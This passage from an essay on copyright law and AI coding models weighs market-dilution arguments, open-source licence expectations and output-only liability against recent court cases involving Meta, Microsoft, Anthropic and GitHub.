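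Alsup and Chhabria differ mainly on whether copyright should take account of this harm. Alsup's view fits the usual treatment of software. Altai was free to sell a scheduler built on the same central idea as Computer Associates' scheduler, and Computer Associates had no copyright claim for the customers it lost to the lawful version. If each program a model writes takes only ideas, it is odd to treat a thousand such programs as a copyright injury.

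Chhabria's view is easier to defend because fair use is an excuse for copying. Altai's eight programmers wrote their version without copying ADAPTER, whereas a developer that trains a model first copies millions of works. A judge deciding whether to excuse those copies can reasonably consider how the developer used them and how that use affected the authors' livelihoods, even if none of the output infringes. But Accolade also copied Sega's code to sell competing products, and it won its case. The imaginary model's developer could likewise say that it made the copies only to get at unprotected ideas.

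Plaintiffs in a case about code would still have to prove the harm. Most open-source programmers don't sell copies. They might lose users, contributors or paid support work when people ask a model to write a substitute, but a court would want evidence, and the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost for lack of it. The Authors Alliance, which speaks for authors who want their work to spread widely, doubts in *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) that dilution is a serious problem. It argues that AI has so far tended to help people create instead of replacing them.

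Market dilution was still an unsettled theory in September 2026, according to Law360's *IP Notebook*. That month another appeal court, the Third Circuit, ruled against a legal research company that had trained a search tool on material from its competitor Westlaw. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case. Lawyers expect plaintiffs to try its reasoning in generative AI cases anyway.

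### What the authors expected

Many programmers published their code years before anyone could train a useful coding model on it. They expected other programmers to read it, and perhaps to send back corrections or offer them work. They object that letting people learn from their code didn't amount to consenting to have models trained on it.

O'Brien makes this a legal complaint by pointing to the licences. Developers offered their work "on those terms", he told Vaughan-Nichols, and companies building AI tools should honour them. This argument is strong when code is copied without its notices, but much weaker against the imaginary model, which makes no copies for its users. A programmer may study a copyleft program and write an original one without including the first author's notice, and by the same reading of the licence, so could a model that had learned only the program's ideas.

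Free-software licences deliberately let anyone run and study a program for any purpose, including purposes its author dislikes. An author may have hoped that only individual people would do so, but a court will normally look at the licence's wording.

The complaint has more force as a point about fairness. Someone who shares code with a community may expect its members to give something back, and a company that sells access to a model might return neither credit nor code. But the same objection would apply to a company that hired thousands of programmers to study public code and sold their services without contributing anything. Any unfairness comes from taking without giving back and doesn't depend on how the model learns.

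### Judging only the output

Instead of adopting special rules, the law could leave learning unregulated and judge only the output. Courts already treat people this way. In George Harrison's case, the question was whether he had copied "He's So Fine" in his own song, not whether he should have been allowed to listen to it. A court would then not need a theory of how models learn, and the imaginary model would hardly ever infringe.

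AI companies make similar arguments as part of their defence. Microsoft has told a New York court that Copilot rarely copies books (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books*). In a case brought by music publishers over 499 sets of lyrics, Anthropic argues that courts must judge training separately from output. It also attributes any lyrics in Claude's output to users' choices (PayAuthors, 2026, *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports*). The day after the *Doe v. GitHub* ruling, Anthropic told the judge that the decision supported its defence against the publishers' DMCA claim. The courts had not ruled on any of these arguments by mid-October 2026.

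Law professors Nguyen and Porter (2025) argue that claims about training have merit in their own right, because American courts have applied the concept of copying to code and other new technologies for almost three decades. A developer who puts a program into a data set has copied it, whatever the model later writes. They think a fair use defence would "swallow copyright law". Their objection also applies to the imaginary model, since its developer had to copy the programs before training it.

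An output rule also has a practical weakness for real models. A programmer who gets ten lines from a model usually can't tell whether they came from someone else's program, and after *Doe v. GitHub* the model's failure to supply a notice doesn't by itself violate section 1202(b). If courts also hold users responsible for what a model writes, the person least able to recognise a copied passage could be liable for it. The Munich court avoided this by holding OpenAI responsible. A model's developer can compare output with the training data before a user receives it, which an individual programmer can't do.
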